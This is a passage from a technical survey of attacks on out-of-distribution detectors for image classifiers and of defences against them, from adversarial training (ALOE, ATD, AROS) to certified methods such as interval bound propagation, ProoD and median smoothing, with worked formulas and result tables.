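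To raise the detector's score, Inkawhich and colleagues started with random noise and moved its features towards the name of a chosen class. A detector with the same weights as the model used in the attack accepted all of these images at the threshold that accepts 95% of genuine ones. A popular CLIP model not used in the attack accepted 69.4% when the known classes were pets and 82.6% when they were twenty ImageNet classes. Because the images started as noise, these results are weaker evidence about natural photographs of unfamiliar things.

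Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, cover that case with a much more thorough attack, which ran PGD for 1,000 steps from ten random starting points and changed both the ID and the OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, CATEX, a CLIP-based detector, fell from 88.3% to 0.8% at 8/255. With ImageNet as the ID data and iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as the OOD data, it fell from 97.9% to 2.0% at 4/255. DHM, a detector that doesn't use CLIP, separated unaltered CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images perfectly, but fell to 57.7% under Gaussian noise from a standard set of image corruptions and to 1.8% under the attack.

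Better base models have clearly improved detection on unaltered images, but there is little evidence that they have made the scores harder to attack. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that OOD work with these models has mostly left out adversarial inputs.

*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) observes that the similarity scores can be overconfident on OOD inputs even without an attacker. Its detector, MM-Log, combines an adapted version of CLIP with the original and lowers the score when the two disagree. An input that exploits a quirk of the adapted version must then also score as in-distribution under the original. This resembles Fort's ensemble and may make an attack harder. But the paper's proof concerns the penalty for disagreement and doesn't bound how far an attacker could move the combined score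 by optimising against both versions at once.

The underlying features remain fragile. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports that a 100-step PGD attack reduced an undefended CLIP model's classification accuracy on ImageNet from 69.6% to 0.0%. The test measured classification rather than OOD scores, but a detector such as MCM computes its score from the same image-text comparison that CLIP uses to classify.

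## Defences that retrain the model, 2019 to 2025

Ordinary training doesn't control how a detector's score changes when an image changes slightly, so an obvious remedy is to train on attacked images. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD against the current network for each batch of images, then updates the weights so that the network does better on the perturbed copies. The developer then runs the attack on the next batch against the updated network.

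Researchers first used adversarial training to protect classifiers, so the basic version perturbs only ID images. It helps detectors somewhat. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tested it with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and attacked both the ID and the OOD test images with a budget of 1/255. After adversarial training, MSP averaged 66.73% AUROC over six OOD datasets, compared with 10.34% after ordinary training. Most later defences also include OOD images in the training data, which this version does not.

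### Training on attacked outliers

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018, trains the classifier to give every class the same probability on a large collection of outliers, which are training images that belong to none of the ID classes. In the test by Chen and colleagues, its AUROC fell from 98.54% on unaltered images to 25.13% under attack.

Hein and colleagues had run into the same problem with noise images, where training lowered the confidence at each image but not around it. Their solution was ACET, short for adversarial confidence enhanced training. It searches the neighbourhood of each outlier $u_j$ for the point where the classifier is most confident, and lowers the confidence there:

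$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_{j}\; \max_{\lVert \delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\, \log \max_k p_k(u_j+\delta)$$

The first term is the usual classification loss on $N$ ID images, the second covers $M$ outliers, and $\kappa$ sets the balance between them.

ACET did much better under attack in a 2020 test than in a 2022 one. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and attacked CIFAR-100 images with a budget of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255. ACET had an AUROC of 74.5%, compared with 11.0% for outlier exposure. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2022) reports 4.0% for ACET at the same budget. The researchers had retrained ACET with a different network and different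 outliers, so stronger attacks may not explain the whole drop. They also found that ACET's training was inconsistent and sometimes produced almost no robustness.

Models like this are hard to test because training flattens their score as much as possible around outliers. If all the units in a ReLU layer receive negative inputs, they output zero and the gradient is zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, even if a small step would reach a point with high confidence. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points, including a lower-contrast copy of the image, and added a random-search attack that needs no gradients.

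ALOE, the defence by Chen and colleagues, protects ID images as well. Its objective has two parts:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\, \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\left[-\log p_y(x+\delta)\right] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\, \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(u+\delta)\right]$$

The first part finds the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the correct class $y$, and trains the network to keep that probability high. This also protects MSP, because the largest probability can't be smaller than that of the correct class. The second part finds the perturbation that makes the network most confident about an outlier. With ten classes, its loss is 2.30 when all the probabilities are equal. If the house number gets probability 0.99 for one class and the other nine split the rest equally, the loss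 is 6.12. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5.

At a budget of 1/255, ALOE reached an AUROC of 91.26% on CIFAR-10, or 92.69% with the ODIN score. Its classification accuracy was 93.89%, close to an ordinary network's 94.08%. But its AUROC fell to 75.52% at 4/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ALOE for a budget of 8/255 and then attacked its MSP score at that budget. The AUROC was 66.4% with ID images attacked, 53.8% with OOD images attacked and 28.7% with both. It was 84.3% on unaltered images, so training for the larger budget may have hurt ordinary detection too, though the test sets differed from the original ones.

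*ATOM* (2020) focuses on which outliers to train on. It illustrates the idea with ID data in a few clusters and outliers scattered evenly around them. Most of these outliers are far from any cluster, so the network can reject them all with a loose boundary that leaves gaps next to the ID data. ATOM therefore trains on outliers close to the current boundary, which tightens it and leaves a margin for perturbations.

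ATOM defends only against score-raising attacks, so it was bound to do badly when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked ID images. Its results against score-raising attacks were mixed. In the tests by Meinke and colleagues at 0.01, its AUROC was 21.7% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. With the two datasets swapped, its AUROC was 50.3%, much better than an ordinary network's 0.4%, but its classification accuracy was 68.32%, compared with 77.38% for the ordinary network.

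### ATD: generating outliers as features

Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that ALOE's approach works only if the training outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs that the detector will meet later, and usually they don't. Their own defence, ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), generates extra outliers. It has three components:

1. **A robust feature extractor.** They adversarially train a classifier on the ID data and remove its last layer. What remains is a function $f$ that turns an image into features and changes relatively little under attack.
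2. **A generator.** This network $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into artificial feature vectors. Its training rewards vectors that the third component mistakes for the features of ID images.
3. **A discriminator.** This network $D$ takes a feature vector and outputs the probability that it came from an ID image. That probability is the detector's score.

The generator and the discriminator train against each other:

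$$\min_G \max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}} \log \min_{\delta} D(f(x+\delta)) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}} \log\left(1-\max_{\delta} D(f(u+\delta))\right) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)$$

The discriminator trains on ID images attacked to lower their scores, real outliers attacked to raise their scores, and generated features that are not attacked. The real outliers are photographs of food. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.5. The generated features need no attack because the generator already produces them to fool the discriminator. The generator outputs features instead of whole images because features have far fewer dimensions, which lets it cover a wider range of outliers.

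On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, ATD had an AUROC of 94.3% on unaltered images, 83.7% with ID images attacked, 86.2% with OOD images attacked and 69.3% with both attacked. AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of four attacks, lowered the AUROC with both attacked only to 68.8%. The robust features contributed most, since that AUROC fell to 2.9% with an ordinary feature extractor but only to 51.1% with ordinary training of the discriminator.

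These averages include easy OOD datasets such as MNIST. Mirzaei and Mathis tested ATD against CIFAR-100 images with 1,000 steps of PGD, and AUROC fell from 82.0% to 37.1%. Under the same attack, AUROC was between 59.8% and 68.1% on three scenery datasets (Places, LSUN and iSUN). The choice of test images therefore probably explains much of the gap between the two evaluations.

### Interval bound propagation

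Later attacks undermined several of these results, and even ATD's figures are only upper limits on its worst-case AUROC. GOOD and ProoD avoid this problem by calculating a bound on the score that holds for every perturbation within the budget.

The calculation uses interval bound propagation (IBP). It starts with the interval that each pixel value can reach under attack, and works out layer by layer which interval each unit's output must lie in. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), which places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training, writes each interval as a centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$. A layer with weights $W$ and offsets $b$ turns them into

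$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r$$

A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and an offset of −0.5 receives the inputs 0.5 and 0.3, and an attack can change each input by up to 0.1. The centre of the neuron's output range is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the radius is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3. Any attack within this budget therefore leaves the output between −0.1 and 0.5, or between 0 and 0.5 after a ReLU.

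For this neuron the bounds are exact, but they become loose when neurons depend on each other. Suppose a second neuron has the same weights, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The true difference is always 0. IBP tracks only the two separate intervals, so its bounds include the case where one output is 0.5 and the other is 0, and the difference is bounded between −0.5 and 0.5. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, call this the wrapping effect and show that it makes IBP's bounds far from optimal even in linear networks. The errors can build up over many layers.

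Other methods give tighter bounds, but IBP takes little compute and, as *Position* (2025) notes, is more general. Developers can also tighten IBP's bounds by including them in the training objective, so that the network learns weights for which IBP works well.

### GOOD and ProoD

Bitterwolf and colleagues' method, GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), uses interval bound propagation (IBP) to bound the difference between every pair of logits under attack for each training outlier, and trains the network to make the largest bound small. If no logit can exceed any other by more than 0.5, for example, a ten-class classifier's confidence is at most $1/(1+9e^{-0.5})$, or 15.5%, for any attack within the budget. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with GOOD was guaranteed to stay below 22.7% under any attack within a budget of 0.01. An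 attack on a classifier trained with outlier exposure raised its confidence on the same photograph from 15% to 100%.

With SVHN digits as the ID data, the full version of GOOD guaranteed an AUROC of 97.3% against CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 0.03. CIFAR-10 was harder as ID data, partly because the outlier collection contained some images of CIFAR-10 classes, and a network can't be both confident and undecided about images of trucks, for example. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore enforced the guarantee only for the easiest 80% of the outliers in each batch. Against CIFAR-100, this raised the AUROC on unaltered images from 70.0% to 85.6% and lowered the guaranteed AUROC from 54.2% to 42.3%.

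Bitterwolf and colleagues reported almost no loss of classification accuracy, but they compared GOOD with an ordinary network of a similar shallow design, which was only 90.1% accurate. IBP's bounds are too loose for the deeper networks that are more accurate. GOOD also did not scale to more classes. When Meinke and colleagues tried to train it on CIFAR-100, its accuracy stayed below 25%.

ProoD, which Meinke and colleagues built to avoid these costs, leaves classification to a network of any design. A separate five-layer discriminator estimates the probability $p(\text{ID}\mid x)$ that the input is in-distribution, and only this small network has to work with IBP. The combined output for class $y$ is

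$$p(y\mid x) = p(y\mid x,\text{ID})\; p(\text{ID}\mid x) + \frac{1}{K}\left(1-p(\text{ID}\mid x)\right)$$

If the discriminator gives the input a low probability of being in-distribution, the classifier's prediction gets little weight and the output is nearly uniform. Suppose IBP proves that no perturbation of the house number can raise $p(\text{ID}\mid x)$ above 0.2. Even if the classifier assigns probability 1 to one class, the combined confidence is at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28.

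ProoD also removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks far from the data. The weights in the last layer of its discriminator are all negative. As the pixel values grow without limit, the outputs of the discriminator's last ReLU layer normally grow too, and the negative weights then drive $p(\text{ID}\mid x)$ towards zero and the combined confidence towards $1/K$.

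Meinke and colleagues compared the methods using CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. They attacked only the OOD images, with a budget of 0.01. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Classification accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01 | 90.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.91 | 91.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
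| ACET | 93.43 | 86.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 93.63 | 78.3 | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| GOOD (80%) | 87.39 | 76.7 | 57.1 | 47.1 |
| ProoD | 94.99 | 89.8 | 46.8 | 46.1 |

ProoD keeps the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, but its worst-case AUROC must lie between 46.1% and 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. The guarantee rules out a collapse to near zero, but it does not make the detector useful under attack. The guaranteed AUROC was higher, between 57.5% and 67.4%, when the in-distribution data were high-resolution photographs of nine kinds of animals and the out-of-distribution inputs were photographs of flowers, aircraft and cars. No method at the time, including ProoD, could give a useful guarantee for FPR95.

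The guarantee covers only score-raising attacks at a budget less than a third of 8/255. An operator who also wants protection for ID images can combine the discriminator with an adversarially trained classifier. In *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), an earlier version of the ProoD paper, this combination had an AUROC of 75.6% against CIFAR-100 under a score-raising attack. The guaranteed AUROC was just 14.3%, and classification accuracy fell to 87.35%. (DISTRO, a later method, reuses ProoD's discriminator and adds a certificate based on noise.)

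### AROS: features that return to a stable point

Mirzaei and Mathis returned to the full budget of 8/255 with AROS, which needs no outlier images. Like ATD, it starts from an adversarially trained classifier without its last layer. It then fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples very unlikely points from it to use as artificial OOD features.

The next component is a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that treats the features as the starting state $z(0)$ of a system that changes over time:

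$$\frac{dz}{dt} = h(z)$$

Its output is the state at a later time. An equilibrium is a state at which $h(z)=0$, so the system stays there. It is stable in Lyapunov's sense if the system stays close to it whenever it starts close enough, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. A simple example is $dz/dt = -z$, whose equilibrium is zero. If an attack moves the starting state to 0.1, the state shrinks to 0.037 after one unit of time and 0.005 after three.

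An equilibrium of a larger system is stable if all the eigenvalues of the matrix of derivatives of $h$ have negative real parts. AROS's training loss encourages a simpler condition that implies this, namely that every diagonal entry of the matrix is negative and larger in magnitude than the other entries in its row combined. A final layer with orthogonal weights then separates ID from OOD features and pushes their equilibria apart.

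The stability theorem applies near an equilibrium but does not specify how near, and the training loss encourages the theorem's condition without enforcing it. AROS therefore provides no certificate of robustness to a given change in the pixels, and the evidence for its robustness comes from testing it against attacks. Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both the ID and the OOD images at 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

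| Defence | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 94.2 | 1.6 | 89.2 | 4.7 |
| ALOE | 78.8 | 16.1 | 83.5 | 26.6 |
| ATD | 82.0 | 37.1 | 87.9 | 39.0 |
| AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 | 93.0 | 86.4 |

AROS also performed well with all thousand ImageNet classes as the ID data. Against iNaturalist photographs, an attack at 4/255 reduced its AUROC from 84.6% to 75.3%. The stability terms in the loss seem to account for most of the method's performance. The full method had an AUROC of 80.1% against attacked CIFAR-100 images. Removing the stability terms lowered this to 17.6%, while adding real outlier images to the full method raised it only to 81.6%.

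A layer that shrinks perturbations also shrinks gradients, which could make PGD less effective without making the detector safer. Mirzaei and Mathis partly address this by testing AROS with AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, and with a stronger adaptive version. AROS's AUROC fell to 78.9% under AutoAttack and 76.4% under the adaptive version. AROS was far more robust than ATOM, ALOE and ATD in these tests, but the results come from its own developers, and ATD also scored considerably better in its developers' tests than in later ones.

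### The sharpness-aware geometric defence

Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also avoid outlier data. Adversarial training tends to settle on weights where a small change raises the loss sharply, so their method, SaGD, looks for the nearby weights with the highest loss and computes each update from the gradient there, which favours flatter regions. The network maps images onto two curved spaces, a hypersphere and a hyperbolic space, to capture different kinds of structure in the ID data. An image gets a high score if its features lie close to those of training images.

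The reported figures for SaGD are higher than those for AROS. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and a budget of 8/255, SaGD had an average AUROC of 95.77% on unaltered images and 94.70% under a ten-step PGD attack. Li and colleagues measured 94.15% and 79.63% for ATD.

These numbers probably don't measure resistance to attacks on the score. Li and colleagues used standard attacks from a software toolbox and don't describe adapting them to the detector. In their PGD test, an undefended Mahalanobis detector still had an AUROC of 73.58%, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues reduced the AUROC of one to 0.0% by attacking its score directly. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, SaGD did slightly better under PGD (88.13%) than without an attack (87.26%), which wouldn't happen if the attack reliably damaged the score. SaGD may well be robust, but confirming that would require testing it with an end-to-end attack.

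### What retraining costs

Every PGD step during training requires another forward and backward pass through the network. ALOE's recipe uses two steps per update at 1/255 and would use nine at 8/255. This is practical for small images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained ATD in five hours on a single consumer graphics card, plus about nine hours for the feature extractor. Meinke and colleagues considered that ACET and ATOM needed too much computation to train at ImageNet resolution. Computing power was not the only obstacle, because when Mirzaei and Mathis reported ImageNet results for ATOM, ALOE and ATD two years later, the AUROCs under attack were between 7.3% and 21.8% with textures as the OOD data.

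Every method here except AROS and SaGD also needs outlier data. ALOE and GOOD used 80 Million Tiny Images, which was scraped from the web. Meinke and colleagues switched to another collection because of concerns about offensive labels in Tiny Images, and found that all the methods then separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 poorly. A hospital or factory would have to collect outliers for its own kind of image and remove any that belong to its ID classes.

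The need to retrain also rules out these defences for most uses on a finished model. An operator who has already validated a classifier would have to replace it and validate the new one, and few users of a large model such as CLIP could afford to train it again. ATD and AROS rely on adversarially trained features, so adding only a robust detector to an existing model is not enough. With ordinary features, AROS's AUROC against attacked CIFAR-100 images dropped from 80.1% to 56.7%.

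ProoD is a partial exception because its guarantee depends only on the discriminator, so an operator could train that small network separately and combine it with an existing classifier. Meinke and colleagues found that this works, though the guarantees are weaker than when the classifier trains with the discriminator in place.

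## From averaging noisy copies to taking their median, 2019 to 2020

Smoothing summarises a trained network's output over many noisy copies of an image, without changing the network. An attacker tunes a perturbation to the network's gradients around one image. If the noise is much larger than the perturbation, the smoothed output depends on a neighbourhood of images, and it is harder for an attacker to change the network's output on all of them at once.

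Researchers first developed the technique for classifiers, where each noisy copy produces a class label and the summary is a majority vote.

### The majority vote and its guarantee

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P\left(f(x+G)=c\right), \qquad G\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

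Here $G$ contains an independent Gaussian random number for every pixel value, and the noise level $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. If $p$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier provably returns the same class for every perturbation whose $\ell_2$ size is below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function $\Phi(t)$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share back to $t$. For example, 90% of the distribution lies below 1.28, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. If the noise level is 0.25 and 90% of the noisy copies of a truck photograph get the label "truck", no perturbation smaller than 0.32 can change the majority label. If 99% get that label, this radius increases to 0.58.

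An attack that moves every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255 has an $\ell_2$ size of 0.22, so a radius of 0.32 covers it. Moving every value by 8/255 gives a size of 1.74, which is far outside that radius.

### Why overlapping clouds of noise limit an attacker

The noisy copies form a cloud around the image. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the cloud without changing its shape, and the network's output for any given image stays the same. The vote can therefore change only because the system samples some images more often and others less often.

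The old and new clouds are identical in every direction at right angles to $\delta$. Along $\delta$ they are two bell curves with standard deviation $\sigma$, whose centres are $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ apart. If $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is half of $\sigma$, the curves share 80% of their area, so no class can gain or lose more than 20 percentage points of the vote, for any network. If $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ equals $\sigma$, the overlap is 62% and the limit is 38 points.

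This also explains why the noise can be much larger than the perturbation it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 typically has an $\ell_2$ size of 13.9, more than 40 times the radius of 0.32. Cohen and colleagues describe the noise as drowning out the attack.

The exact radius comes from a worst case. Suppose that a share $p$ of the original cloud gets the label "truck", and consider all the classifiers that fit this fact. The one that loses the most truck votes starts with the images whose frequency falls by the largest factor when the cloud moves, and assigns "truck" to just enough of them to make up the share $p$. These images fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. After the move, the truck share is

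$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

A share of 90% can fall to 78% when the perturbation is half the noise level, and to 61% when the two are equal. It can fall to 50% when the perturbation is 1.28 times the noise level, and the formula for $R$ comes from solving for this 50% point.

Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same procedure. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is the largest provable from the vote shares alone, because the worst-case classifier with those shares changes its answer just beyond that radius. Real networks differ from the worst case, so their true radii can be larger.

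*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that the bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the size of the perturbation. It therefore applies to networks of any depth, whereas bounds from interval bound propagation are too loose for deep ones. Cohen and colleagues used it with a ResNet-50 on full-size ImageNet photographs, which was not possible with any other certified defence at the time. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49% of the test images.

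### Why the mean is a poor summary of an OOD score

The obvious way to summarise many noisy OOD scores is to average them, which works reasonably well for some scores. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, averaged the softmax probability of each class over the noisy copies because they wanted to certify the classifier's confidence. A majority vote ignores confidence, so a copy classified as "truck" with 51% confidence counts as much as one classified with 99%.

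A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the bound for vote shares also holds for an average probability. But it can be very pessimistic. If a classifier gives every image a probability of exactly 0.55, no perturbation can change the average. But the bound depends only on the average, so it must also hold for a classifier that gives probability 1 to 55% of the cloud and 0 to the rest. For a perturbation of half the noise level, the bound therefore guarantees an average of only 0.35.

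Kumar and colleagues tightened this by recording how the probabilities are distributed. They chose a series of levels, bounded the share of noisy copies above each level, and combined these into a bound on the average. This certified many more images on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the calculation still requires the lowest or highest value the score can take.

MSP and GEN both have such limits. With ten classes and $\gamma = 0.1$, GEN lies between about −7.9 and 0. The energy score has no such limits because it grows with the logits. The Mahalanobis score can't exceed zero, but it has no lower limit.

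Without limits, a single extreme score can dominate the average. Suppose a detector with a threshold of 8 scores nine noisy copies of the house number:

6.7, 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.1, 7.2, 7.3, 7.5, 18.5

Eight of the nine copies score clearly below the threshold of 8, but the mean is 8.37, so the detector would accept the image. The median, the fifth score in the sorted list, is 7.1. If the last score were 185 instead of 18.5, the mean would rise to 26.9 and the median would still be 7.1. The median exceeds 8 only if at least five of the nine scores do. One already does, so an attacker would have to raise four more.

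The guarantee for the mean has a related problem. If the score always lies between $l$ and $u$, and its mean over the noisy copies is $m$, the mean after a perturbation is at most

$$l + (u-l)\;\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{m-l}{u-l}\right) + \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

If the mean energy is 7.1 and the perturbation is half the noise level, the bound allows the mean to rise to 11.0 when the energy can range from 0 to 20, and to 16.7 when it can range from 0 to 100. In either case, the detector can't guarantee a rejection, even if every noisy copy scored exactly 7.1. If the score has no upper limit, there is no bound, because a tiny fraction of the noisy copies could have enormous scores that the perturbation makes more common.

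Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give these reasons for abandoning the mean. They also point out that the bound is loosest when the mean is near the middle of the range, so the strength of the guarantee depends partly on where the score lies.

More recent work makes the case against the mean less absolute. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, replace the range with the variance $C$ of the noisy scores, and prove that a perturbation can shift the mean by at most

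$$\sqrt{C}\;\sqrt{e^{\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2/\sigma^2}-1}$$

For a perturbation of half the noise level, this bound is 0.53 standard deviations. If the eight ordinary scores above were the whole distribution, the mean could shift by at most 0.12. With the outlier included, the limit is 1.9, so the bound is useful only if extreme scores are rare or mild. Zhang and Frank tighten it further with an estimate of how steeply the smoothed score changes. On three synthetic functions, their method certified larger radii than one that discards the most extreme outputs before averaging. But they estimate the variance and steepness from samples, and their confidence intervals are only approximately valid when the number of samples is finite, whereas the median's guarantee is exact.

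### The median-smoothing lemma

Chiang and colleagues replaced the mean with a percentile of the noisy scores. Write $h_p(x)$ for the value that a share $p$ of the noisy scores fall at or below, so $h_{0.5}(x)$ is the median. Their lemma says that for every perturbation with $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon$,

$$h_{\underline p}(x) \;\leq\; h_p(x+\delta) \;\leq\; h_{\overline p}(x)$$

where

$$\underline p = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \overline p = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

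For the median, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)$ is zero, so the two shares are $\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)$. The median of the attacked image's noisy scores must lie between these two percentiles of the original image's noisy scores.

| Perturbation divided by noise level | Lower percentile | Upper percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40th | 60th |
| 0.5 | 31st | 69th |
| 1 | 16th | 84th |
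| 2 | 2nd | 98th |

The proof turns the score back into a vote. For any cut-off $c$, each noisy copy counts as 1 if its score is at most $c$ and 0 otherwise. The average is the share of copies that score at most $c$. This share lies between 0 and 1 even if the score itself has no limits, so the bound for vote shares applies. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved a convenient form of that bound, in which $\Phi^{-1}$ of the share changes by at most $\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma$.

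Suppose the perturbation is at most half the noise level, and let $c$ be the 69th percentile of the original noisy scores. Before the attack, 69% of the copies score at most $c$, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.69)$ is 0.5. The attack can reduce this inverse-normal value by at most 0.5, to zero. Since $\Phi(0)$ is 50%, at least half the copies still score at most $c$, so the median can't be above $c$. By the symmetric argument, the median can't fall below the 31st percentile.

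The bound is therefore tight when the noisy scores near the median are close together, however extreme the others are. If the nine scores above were the full distribution, the outlier would make up the top 11%. It would affect the upper bound only for perturbations larger than about 1.2 times the noise level, which push the upper percentile past the 89th.

Chiang and colleagues give the example of noisy scores that follow a standard normal distribution. Because these scores are unbounded, the range-based bound on the mean is useless, but the median stays within $\epsilon/\sigma$ of zero.

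Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, used the same thresholding step for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. Thresholding removed the need for a bounded score and let them use about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, compared with around 10,000 for earlier methods.

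Chiang and colleagues developed the lemma for object detection, where a network draws boxes around objects in a photograph and an attacker may try to move or remove the boxes. Later papers applied it to image-quality scores, which, like OOD scores, assign one number to each image. *Stochastic BIQA* (2024) uses median smoothing because the mean is more sensitive to outliers. *FS-IQA* (2025) adds the noise to the network's features instead of the pixels.

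### Estimating the bounds from a finite sample

No one can compute the exact percentiles for a large network, because that would require its score on every possible noisy copy. Instead, the system draws $n$ copies and sorts their scores from $K_1$, the lowest, to $K_n$, the highest. The 69th of 100 sorted scores is a reasonable estimate of the 69th percentile, but by chance it will often be too low. That would make the certificate invalid, so a safe upper bound has to come from further up the list.

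Each noisy copy has a probability $\overline p$ of scoring below the true percentile, like a biased coin toss. If fewer than $q$ of the $n$ copies do so, then $K_q$ is at or above that percentile. For a continuous score, the probability of this is

$$P\left(K_q \geq h_{\overline p}(x)\right) = \sum_{i=0}^{q-1}\binom{n}{i}\,\overline p^{\,i}\,(1-\overline p)^{n-i}$$

(Chiang and colleagues print the sum from 1 to $q$, which is off by one.) The system picks the smallest $q$ for which this probability reaches the required confidence. With 100 copies, a perturbation of half the noise level and 99.9% confidence, the upper bound is the 84th score. With 10,000 copies it is roughly the 7,060th, much closer to the true 69th percentile. The lower bound is symmetric, so with 100 copies it is the 17th score.

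Too few copies can make a certificate impossible. If the perturbation equals the noise level, the upper bound has to exceed the 84th percentile. With 20 copies, even the highest score does so only 97% of the time, so a certificate that requires higher confidence needs more copies.

Classifiers face the same limit. Even if all $n$ copies get the same label, the true vote share could be slightly below 100%, so the provable radius is finite. At 99.9% confidence, this radius is at most 1.5 times the noise level with 100 unanimous copies and about 3.8 times with 100,000.

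This makes certification much slower than ordinary use. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies to certify each image, which took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. With 100 copies, their ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and was still 65% accurate. An operator could likewise run a median-smoothed detector with fewer copies and calculate certificates offline on a test set. The deployed detector would then use a rougher estimate of the median than the one in the proof, so an input close to the threshold could be classified either way by chance.

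### From the lemma to a detector

A median-smoothed detector flags an image if the median score of its noisy copies is below the threshold $\tau$. The lemma gives three possible results for a chosen perturbation budget.

- If the upper bound is below $\tau$, the image stays flagged under every perturbation within the budget.
- If the lower bound is at or above $\tau$, the image stays accepted.
- If $\tau$ lies between the two bounds, there is no certificate. An attack may or may not exist.

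Suppose the detector scores 100 noisy copies of the house number with a noise level of 0.25, and the 84th score in sorted order is 7.6. The threshold is 8, so with 99.9% confidence, no score-raising attack with an $\ell_2$ size below 0.125 can get this image accepted. If the 84th score were 8.3, the detector would still flag the house number but could not certify it.

For a fixed threshold, this rule is the same as a majority vote, because the median is below the threshold when more than half of the noisy copies score below it and are flagged. If 90% are flagged, the certified radius is 1.28 times the noise level, as in the truck example. The percentile version is more informative because it bounds the score itself, so researchers can try any threshold or calculate a guaranteed AUROC. To calculate this for an attack on the OOD images, they would replace each OOD score with its upper bound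 and leave the ID scores unchanged.

A deployed detector receives an image that an attacker may already have altered, and it never sees the original. The certificate still helps because $\ell_2$ distance is symmetric. If the received image is within the budget of the original, the original is also within the budget of the received image. A certified acceptance therefore means that the detector would have accepted the original too, so the attack didn't change the decision. The decision can still be wrong, because the lemma can also certify an acceptance when the smoothed detector mistakes an unaltered house number for an ID image.

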